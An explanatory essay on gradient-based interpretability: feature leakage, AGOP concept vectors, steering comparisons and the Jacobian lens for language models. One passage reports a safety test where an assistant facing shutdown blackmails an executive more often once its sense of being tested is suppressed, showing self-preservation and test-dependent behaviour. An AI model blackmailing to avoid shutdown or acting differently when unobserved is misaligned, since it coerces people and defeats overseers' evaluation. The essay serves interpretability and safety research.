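Shah and colleagues built a dataset whose informative pixels they knew, to find out why ordinary gradients did so badly. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost no predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients marked both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit.

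When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary gradients, too, marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when the gradient at one image also marks places where informative features appear in other images.

Shah and colleagues analyse a simpler case with ten inputs. The label is 1 or −1. One of the first five inputs, chosen at random, equals the label, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five inputs classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five, whichever one holds the label. They prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have equal gradients for these five inputs while separating the classes by the largest possible margin. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

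The gradient is a faithful measure of sensitivity here, because the output would respond to a signal in any of the five positions. They treat its result as a failure, which it is only if the gradient is supposed to measure each input's contribution. Gradient times input measures contribution correctly, assigning all the attribution to the one input that holds the signal.

The equal gradients also reflect a real weakness, because when the label is 1, lowering all five inputs by 0.35 lowers the sum from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the decision. Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of this size. That network computes a different function, and its gradient highlighted only the input with the signal.

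### Replacing features with real ones

In their lipstick experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used neither blank patches nor retraining. The classifier's AGOP suggested that it relied on the eyes. To check this, they replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips. They then replaced the eyes instead, using the region the AGOP marked.

| Test photographs | Accuracy | Fall in percentage points |
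|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.79% | |
| Lips replaced | 87.13% | 3.66 |
| Eye region replaced | 63.57% | 27.22 |

This experiment is stronger evidence than a deletion curve because it tests a specific claim against the obvious alternative, and because the altered images still contain faces with eyes and lips. It shows that the network depends much more on the eye region than on the lips, but it doesn't show why. One possible reason is that people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too, so the eyes also carry information about the label.

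Controls of equal area would show how much of the 27-point fall comes from the amount of image replaced. One could replace the same number of pixels on the cheeks or forehead, and enlarge the lip region to match the eye region. If accuracy falls by only 5 points for the cheeks, compared with 27 for the eyes, the location matters, but if it falls by 25 for the cheeks, the AGOP has identified little. Matching the average size of the pixel changes would also help, since replacing dark eyes with light ones alters an image more than replacing one patch of skin with another.

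Giving everyone the same eyes could also push all the predictions towards one class. A better test would use eyes from many people, some with lipstick and some without, and check whether the network's output follows the label of the person who supplied the eyes. This would test the direction of the effect as well as its size.

A planted feature makes such a test easier. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a star to the corner of 1,000 photographs, gold for trucks and black for aeroplanes. The star fitted in 7 × 8 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, and both the first-layer weights and the AGOP highlighted only the star. Planting the star guarantees that it is informative, but not that the network uses it. Giving trucks a black star and aeroplanes a gold one would test whether it does, because the predictions should switch if the network relies on the star.

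The same applies to their joined CIFAR-10 and MNIST images, where the AGOP marked the digit. Swapping digits between images while keeping the photographs would show whether the predictions change with the digit, and both halves would still resemble the training data.

### Removing directions

The natural test for the eigenvectors of M is to remove whole directions instead of pixels. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the top r eigenvectors, and let μ be the mean input.

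1. Replace each test input x with x − VVᵀ(x − μ), which sets its coordinates along the r directions to their average values.
2. Record the root-mean-square change in the logit difference and the share of decisions that change.
3. Repeat this with the first r principal components, which are the directions in which the data vary most.
4. Repeat it with many sets of r random directions.
5. For every set, record how far the inputs moved as well.

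Removing r random directions provides a baseline for the effect of removing any r directions. This baseline is easy to beat because a few random directions usually contain little of the data's variance. Principal components are a harder baseline because removing them changes the images a great deal. If removing the eigenvectors of M affects the output more than removing the principal components does, the reason cannot be that the eigenvectors account for more of the data's variation.

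For example, suppose there are 100 independent inputs and the logit difference is 3a + 0.2c. The input c has a standard deviation of 5, and all the others have a standard deviation of 1. Removing one direction has these effects:

| Direction removed | Typical change in input | Typical change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvector of M | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| First principal component | 5 | 1 |
| Random direction | 1.1 | 0.33 |

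Removing the top eigenvector has about three times the effect of removing the first principal component, although it moves the inputs only a fifth as far.

The test can still mislead if an off-data direction dominates M. In the bank example, the altered score is so steep that removing its leading eigenvector moves each applicant by only about a thousandth of a unit, yet cancels the whole score. The eigenvector would pass the test easily, although applicants barely differ along it. Recording how far the inputs moved reveals the problem. The reverse test, which keeps only the top r directions and checks how many decisions stay the same, is also worth running.

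### Comparisons from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* compared attribution methods for the transformer ViT-B/16 on 565 photographs with outlined objects. Localisation measures how much of the score falls on the object. Pixel flipping is a deletion test over the first 20% of the steps. The last column gives the largest change in the map under small input noise. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. The last row is the paper's own method, tuned for localisation.

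| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Tuned method | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The method that localised objects best did worse than SmoothGrad at pixel flipping, so measuring localisation is a poor substitute for testing faithfulness. SmoothGrad also clearly beat the plain gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues had found that smoothing hardly changed the graininess of this architecture's maps. This suggests that their measure failed to detect a real difference, though the two studies may have used different amounts of noise.

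Methods can also score equally well but give different explanations. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied six versions of a network that plans delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time. Altering the customer with the largest gradient score changed the network's choice in 46% to 52% of steps. Averaged over the six versions, the rates for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were within 2 percentage points of the gradient's.

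The three methods disagreed about which constraints mattered. In an attention-based version of the model, the gradient assigned about 60% of the score to vehicle capacity and demand. Integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows, and DeepLIFT gave the most weight to the current state of the route. Part of the disagreement may be legitimate, since the gradient measures sensitivity and the other two measure contribution. The deletion test could not settle the disagreement because it altered whole customers rather than their individual attributes. Changing only the time windows, and then only the demands, would test the competing attributions.

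Afifi also repeated the deletion test on networks with random weights. In the attention-based versions, altering the top customer still changed 27% of choices, compared with 47% after training. In the versions that represent the customers as a graph, it changed only 12% to 14%. A rate of 47% is therefore much less impressive for the attention-based versions than it would be for the graph-based ones.

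Agreement between methods does not show that they are right, either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a hidden layer's activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 32,768. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and scored each feature by its contribution to the probe's output. They then changed one feature at a time and measured how much GPT-2's own output favored the word "wonderful" over "awful".

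For a nonlinear probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (relative to the average input) correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and slightly negatively with the signed effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention.

That conclusion is sound, but not all of the low correlations are evidence against the attribution methods. The scores describe how the probe uses the features, while the interventions measure how GPT-2 uses them, which may be different. For a linear probe, all three methods give the same, exact contributions, yet the correlation with effect size was still only 0.26, so something other than attribution error must explain the gap.

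Another problem with the signed comparison is that the sign of a feature's average score for the linear probe is mostly chance. The score equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in the test sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences, and both sets come from the same collection of reviews. The probe's weights, which do not involve this difference, had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects. Scores for individual sentences correlated better with those effects than the averages did, but only up to about 0.14.

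In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, a feature that had changed outranked one that had not in 79% of comparisons. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, this happened in only 52%, close to chance, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the sentences. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

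## Directions inside the network and in language models

One can also differentiate a network's output with respect to a hidden layer instead of the input. The resulting directions lie in activation space, so they may correspond to properties that no single pixel or word carries, such as the language of a passage. But hidden layers make it easier to confuse the information in a network's activations with the information its output depends on.

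### The outer product at a hidden layer

Let a(x) be the activation at one hidden layer for the input x, and let s be the rest of the network, so that f(x) = s(a(x)). If J_s is the Jacobian of s at a(x), the matrix for that layer is

M = E[J_sᵀJ_s]

The average still runs over inputs. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* computes M inside the network, where M has only 256 rows, one for each number in the network's summary of a particle event.

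Scale matters here too, and hidden units have no natural scale. Doubling one hidden unit's output and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but reduces the unit's diagonal entry in M to a quarter of its value. Standardising the activations avoids this.

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. A final matrix W_U, the unembedding, converts the last layer's vector into one logit per token. The vector at one position can affect predictions at later positions because the attention layers copy information forward. Jacobian Scopes uses derivatives across positions to score how much each word influenced a single prediction, but finding directions that matter in general requires an average over many texts.

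Averaging the gradient outer products of all the logits would show which directions affect the next token most, but not which of them corresponds to a chosen concept, such as harmfulness. Identifying that direction requires either examples labelled with the concept or a way to translate directions into words.

### Concept vectors from an added predictor

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use labelled examples. They find a concept's direction in five steps.

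1. Collect prompts and label each one 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it does not. As few as 64 prompts can be enough.
2. Run the language model on each prompt and record the last token's activation at every layer.
3. At each layer, train a Recursive Feature Machine, the kernel method that rescales its inputs by its own AGOP, to predict the label from the activation.
4. Compute the AGOP of this predictor and take its top eigenvector as the layer's concept vector.
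5. To detect the concept in new text, project the activations onto the concept vectors and combine the results from all layers. To steer the model towards the concept, add a multiple of each layer's vector to the activations while the model generates text.

For a linear predictor, the top eigenvector of the AGOP is the weight vector. The AGOP therefore extends a linear probe to predictors that depend on several directions or depend nonlinearly on their input. One still has to choose the eigenvector's sign, for instance so that projections increase with the label.

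These gradients are of the added predictor's output, not the language model's. Suppose two hidden units, a and b, both encode whether a text is harmful, but the later layers use only b. The predictor may well use a. Its concept vector would then detect harmful text perfectly, but adding it to the activations would not change the language model's output. The vector would be faithful to the predictor and reflect information in the activations, but it would not show what the language model's output depends on.

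Detection and steering can need different directions even when the model uses every coordinate. Suppose the mean activation is (0, 0) for English texts and (1, 3) for Chinese texts. In both groups, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second a standard deviation of 10. The best linear detector has weights proportional to (100, 0.03), because the second coordinate is too noisy to help much. But the step from the English mean to the Chinese mean is (1, 3), which is about 72 degrees from the detector's direction. Multiplying the detector's weights by the covariance matrix, the correction that Haufe and colleagues proposed for linear models, gives (1, 3) again.

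Beaglehole and colleagues make the same point with a diagram of two classes. They consider it an open question why directions found by classification steer as well as they do in practice.

The detection results are strong, though most of the advantage comes from reading the activations and little from the AGOP. The table gives percent accuracy on three benchmarks about false statements by language models, with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The first two tasks are to detect such statements, and the third is to assign one of six categories to user queries that tend to provoke them.

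| Detector | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best that uses a Recursive Feature Machine | 93.8 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Best that uses only linear or logistic regression | 93.5 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 65.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 60.0 | 54.3 | 39.9 |

The lead over regression is between 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points, and on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild it is smaller than the standard deviation across data splits. The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven, because the detectors were trained on each benchmark's labels while GPT-4o received only a prompt.

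Steering tests the directions on the language model itself. Beaglehole and colleagues asked two models to restate Python programs while adding a vector for JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the translations highest when the vectors came from AGOP, while vectors from principal component analysis produced no valid programs. They also ran 15 randomly chosen programs with top ratings, and 14 worked without changes. All the methods did about equally well at translating between human languages.

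Vectors learned from product reviews rated one to five stars could also move the average rating of generated reviews gradually from low to high. This suggests that the models represent sentiment on a rough scale rather than as two states.

### Comparisons with simpler vectors

How well a concept vector steers depends heavily on which token's activations are used to compute it. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) kept the AGOP method fixed and varied only that token, choosing among tokens in the fixed text that follows every prompt. They tested 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, including moods, personas and fears of particular things.

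Steering succeeded for 74.5% of the fears with the marker that opens this text, and for 9.3% with the next token, the word "assistant". The best token also differed between kinds of concept. Over all the concepts, steering succeeded 49.3% of the time with the token that earlier work had used. Choosing the token at each layer that attended most to the words expressing the concept raised this to 78.2%. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for a concept.

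Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared AGOP vectors with two simpler kinds, the weight vector of a logistic regression and the mean difference (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it). They used 11 tasks, such as writing C++ instead of Python or reasoning step by step, with 50 test prompts each.

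They also compared two ways to set the steering strength. The usual way adds the same multiple of the vector everywhere. Their method computes the multiple from the current activation h as c·h plus a constant, and learns c and the constant at each layer from ten examples of the desired output. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Vector and strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
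|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP, fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Logistic regression, fixed | 66.3 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| Mean difference, fixed | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Random direction, fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| AGOP, learned | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Logistic regression, learned | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 58.9 |
| Mean difference, learned | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |
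| Random direction, learned | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

AGOP vectors were never the best with a fixed strength, but they were best or tied for best on all four models with a learned strength. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop the AGOP method, so they had no obvious reason to favour the simpler vectors.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a learned strength beat every concept vector with a fixed strength. The learned strengths evidently contain much of the information about the task, because training adjusts them to produce the desired outputs. Successful steering with a learned strength is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept. The fixed-strength results are better evidence, since random directions did much worse there.

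Detection separates the directions more clearly, but it also needs a baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B, projecting onto the AGOP vector identified the concept in 96% of cases, averaged over layers and tasks, compared with 66% for a random direction. At the best layer for each task, the random direction reached 92%, so reporting only the best layer would make almost any direction look meaningful.

### The Jacobian lens

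In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method differentiates the language model itself and needs no labels. It estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

Let h be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final be the last layer's vector at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The lens uses the mean Jacobian

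J̄ = E[∂h_final/∂h]

The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives one square matrix per layer. One vector-Jacobian product yields one row, so a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers needs about four million products for 1,000 prompts. After that, reading an activation takes little more than a matrix multiplication:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄h))

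Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that describes the activation. Each row of W_U J̄ is one token's lens vector, a direction in activation space.

Earlier methods have the same form but use other matrices. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly, as if J̄ were the identity, which works best in the last layers. The tuned lens uses a matrix fitted to predict the model's final output from the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step that an activation represents, because the activation also predicts the answer.

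The lens averages the Jacobian itself to keep its signs, which distinguish a change that makes "spider" more likely from one that makes it less likely. Averaging also cancels opposite responses, which is partly intended because it removes effects specific to one prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by swapping concepts inside the model. They expressed part of the activation as a weighted sum of two words' lens vectors, swapped the two weights and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the vectors are perpendicular and the weights are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap makes them 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant".

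In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the model's intermediate layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with one unstated step, swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

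Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This fits a computation that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. It fits less well with the simpler explanation that the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly.

Derivatives are only guaranteed to approximate the effect of small changes, and a swap is a large change. Swaps still work often, which also shows that the lens directions stay useful at step sizes where the linear approximation could easily have failed.

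Another experiment tested whether the lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same information. For each unstated concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers kept the lens part from changing in later layers.

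The same swap often works for different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts, especially numbers, that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

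### When a word in the lens does not affect the output

A word can appear in the lens without influencing what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language, such as Spanish, that the text never names. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer changed to French |
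| Name a famous author in the language | The answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | The model still wrote fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | The answer did not change |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. So a readout is evidence that the activation contains something that can affect the model's words, but only an intervention shows whether a particular output depends on it. The researchers conclude that the lens shows content the model can use for flexible reasoning, while well-practised processing, such as writing fluent Spanish, takes place elsewhere.

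An experiment that removed many lens directions at once supports this distinction. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to produce. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated step, but barely reduced it on sentiment classification or on extracting answers from a text. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

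The lens may also help in safety tests. In one test, an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional." Removing the directions for these and related words lowered the share of responses that called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

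Removing the directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "test" in its reasoning, and that reasoning influences what it writes next. The rise in blackmail could therefore come from the changed text, so this experiment doesn't show that a silent belief was the cause. The single-word answers about spiders and countries don't have this problem.

Gurnee and colleagues state several limits of their own:

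- **Single tokens.** The basic lens has vectors only for concepts that one token can name. A concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, if at all.
- **No relations.** A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them.
- **Unclear readouts.** Some lists of words make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether the cause is noise or a concept they fail to recognise.
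- **Early layers.** In roughly the first third of the network, the lens shows almost nothing. These layers may contain no such concepts, or the lens may fail to read them.
- **Missing plans.** A harmful behaviour that has become automatic might bypass the lens directions, so a harmless readout does not show that a model is safe.

### What the averaging selects

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, examine which directions survive the averaging. For any unit vector v, they write the length of J̄v as a product of three factors:

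‖J̄v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the final layer's response to a step along v. The second, ρ_τ(v), is the share of this size that remains after averaging the responses over later token positions. The third, ρ_c(v), is the share of that remaining size left after also averaging over contexts. Both shares are 1 if the responses always point the same way, and they fall towards 0 as the responses cancel.

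For example, suppose a step along one direction always moves the output by 1. At every later position, a step along another direction moves it by 5 in half of contexts and by −4 in the other half. The table shows how the two averages rank these directions.

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the response, a | 1 | 4.5 |
| Share that survives averaging over positions, ρ_τ | 1 | 1 |
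| Share that survives averaging over contexts, ρ_c | 1 | 0.11 |
| Length under the mean Jacobian | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared response, used by the outer product | 1 | 20.5 |

The mean Jacobian ranks the first direction higher, although the second has a much larger effect in every context. The outer product ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct, because the mean Jacobian measures consistent effects and the outer product measures effects of any kind.

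The singular values of the mean Jacobian can also differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. For example, diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1) each scale one direction ten times as much as the other, but their mean, diag(0.55, 0.55), scales both equally. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open language models, from texts that included news, code, poems and recipes. In each model, the singular values of the mean differed clearly from those of the individual Jacobians. The singular values of a mean Jacobian therefore do not show how many directions the model uses on any one text.

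A direction can have a large singular value even if the activations vary little along it. Suppose the model responds consistently to the first of two coordinates, while its response to the second changes sign between contexts and averages to zero. The mean Jacobian then picks out only the first coordinate. If the activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, this direction explains about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises the share to about 99% without changing any Jacobian.

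This helps to explain why combinations of about 25 lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, a result that Gurnee and colleagues emphasise. The vectors could still have a large influence on the output, but a small share of variance is not itself a sign of importance. As with the bank's altered loan score, a direction along which the data hardly vary can have a large gradient for reasons that never affect real cases. The swaps are better evidence of importance, because they exchange weights already present in an activation and still change the answer.

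The analysis also weakens one argument for a division between flexible and automatic processing. Gurnee and colleagues found that features outside the lens directions mostly concern syntax and other low-level details. But averaging over later positions favours features that stay the same for many tokens, such as topic, and suppresses those that change from word to word, such as part of speech. The lens would therefore miss many syntactic features even if the model used them in flexible reasoning. The language swaps do not depend on this comparison, since they show the same lens vector affecting some tasks and not others.

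To recover features that change quickly, Ostrow and colleagues propose multiplying the responses by a wave that oscillates over token positions before averaging. Responses that change at the same rate as the wave then add up instead of cancelling. In their test, each wave brought out the features that changed at about its rate.

The researchers tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. They could set how long each variable persisted, how fast it changed and how consistently it affected the tokens. When they varied persistence, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run. When they varied the speed of change, the ranking matched the prediction in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The predictions were less exact for consistency across contexts, where the trained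 networks treated an inconsistent variable more consistently than the theory predicted. The researchers have not tested the predicted ranking in a full-sized language model.

### Linear maps that are exact for one input

The "detached Jacobian", which James Golden applied to language models in 2025, reproduces a model's output exactly. Gurnee and colleagues contrast their lens with this method, which treats some parts of the calculation as constants while differentiating. For example, attention forms weighted sums of vectors from different positions, so fixing the weights at their values for the given input makes it linear.

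For example, suppose a single unit computes f(x) = xg(x), where the gate g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Holding the gate constant gives a derivative of 0.881, and multiplying this by the input, 2, gives exactly the output. The ordinary derivative is larger, 1.091, because increasing x also increases g(x).

| Input | Actual output | Gate fixed at its value for x = 2 | Ordinary linear prediction from x = 2 |
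|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

The map with the fixed gate divides the output at x = 2 among its inputs, so it can be used to measure their contributions. The ordinary derivative is more accurate for small changes to the input, but both methods fail at x = −2.

An exact reconstruction does not show that the network is linear, because for any non-zero input and any output, many matrices map the input to the output. The detached Jacobian is interesting because it comes from the network's own gates and attention weights, but these change with the prompt, so each prompt needs its own matrix. The lens instead uses a single matrix for all prompts, but it is not exact for any of them.

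### Features that lie on a circle

Some features have no single direction, however one averages. Suppose a layer represents an angle θ by the two numbers cos θ and sin θ, with all angles equally common, and the output is their product. The gradient of the output with respect to the two numbers is (sin θ, cos θ). As in the earlier example 2ab, the gradients cancel, so the mean Jacobian is (0, 0). The averaged outer product is

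M = diag(½, ½)

This is half the identity matrix, so it identifies the plane but no particular axis within it. If only one eigenvector is kept, the information lost depends on which one the software returns. If it returns the first coordinate axis, the projection is cos θ. For any given value of cos θ, sin θ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best estimate of the output is always zero. If it returns the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the projection is u = (cos θ + sin θ)/√2, and the output is exactly u² − ½. A method that keeps only the top eigenvector, as AGOP steering does, would make this choice arbitrarily.

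In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They could change the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday by changing the position on the circle.

Whether the mean Jacobian fails on a circular representation depends on what the model computes from that representation. To name the current day, a model can give each day a logit that is largest when the activation points towards that day's place on the circle. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activation's two coordinates in the plane of the circle, so its gradient is the same for every activation and the mean Jacobian recovers it.

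The model has to rotate the activation by two sevenths of a circle, or about 103 degrees, to name the day two days later. Other shifts require other rotations. If all seven possible shifts were equally common, the rotation matrices would average to zero, while their outer products would average to the identity. In ordinary text, naming a day is probably much more common than counting forward from it. A lens built from such text may show the day clearly but miss the calculation.

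Steering has a similar difficulty. No fixed vector can move every day forward by two on the circle, because the step from Monday to Wednesday differs from the step from Thursday to Saturday. The seven steps average to zero. A rotation can move every day forward by two exactly.

One can check for such cases by computing both averages at the same layer. For a direction v, the ratio

‖E[J]v‖² / E[‖Jv‖²]

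is 1 if every input gives the same response and 0 if the responses cancel completely. It is 1 for a linear function and 0 for the product of the circle's coordinates. With 1,000 independent inputs, sampling error alone gives a ratio of about 0.001 when the true value is 0. A low ratio along a direction with a large mean squared response means that the model uses the direction differently in different contexts. One should then group the inputs by context, or examine the plane as a whole, before giving the direction a name.
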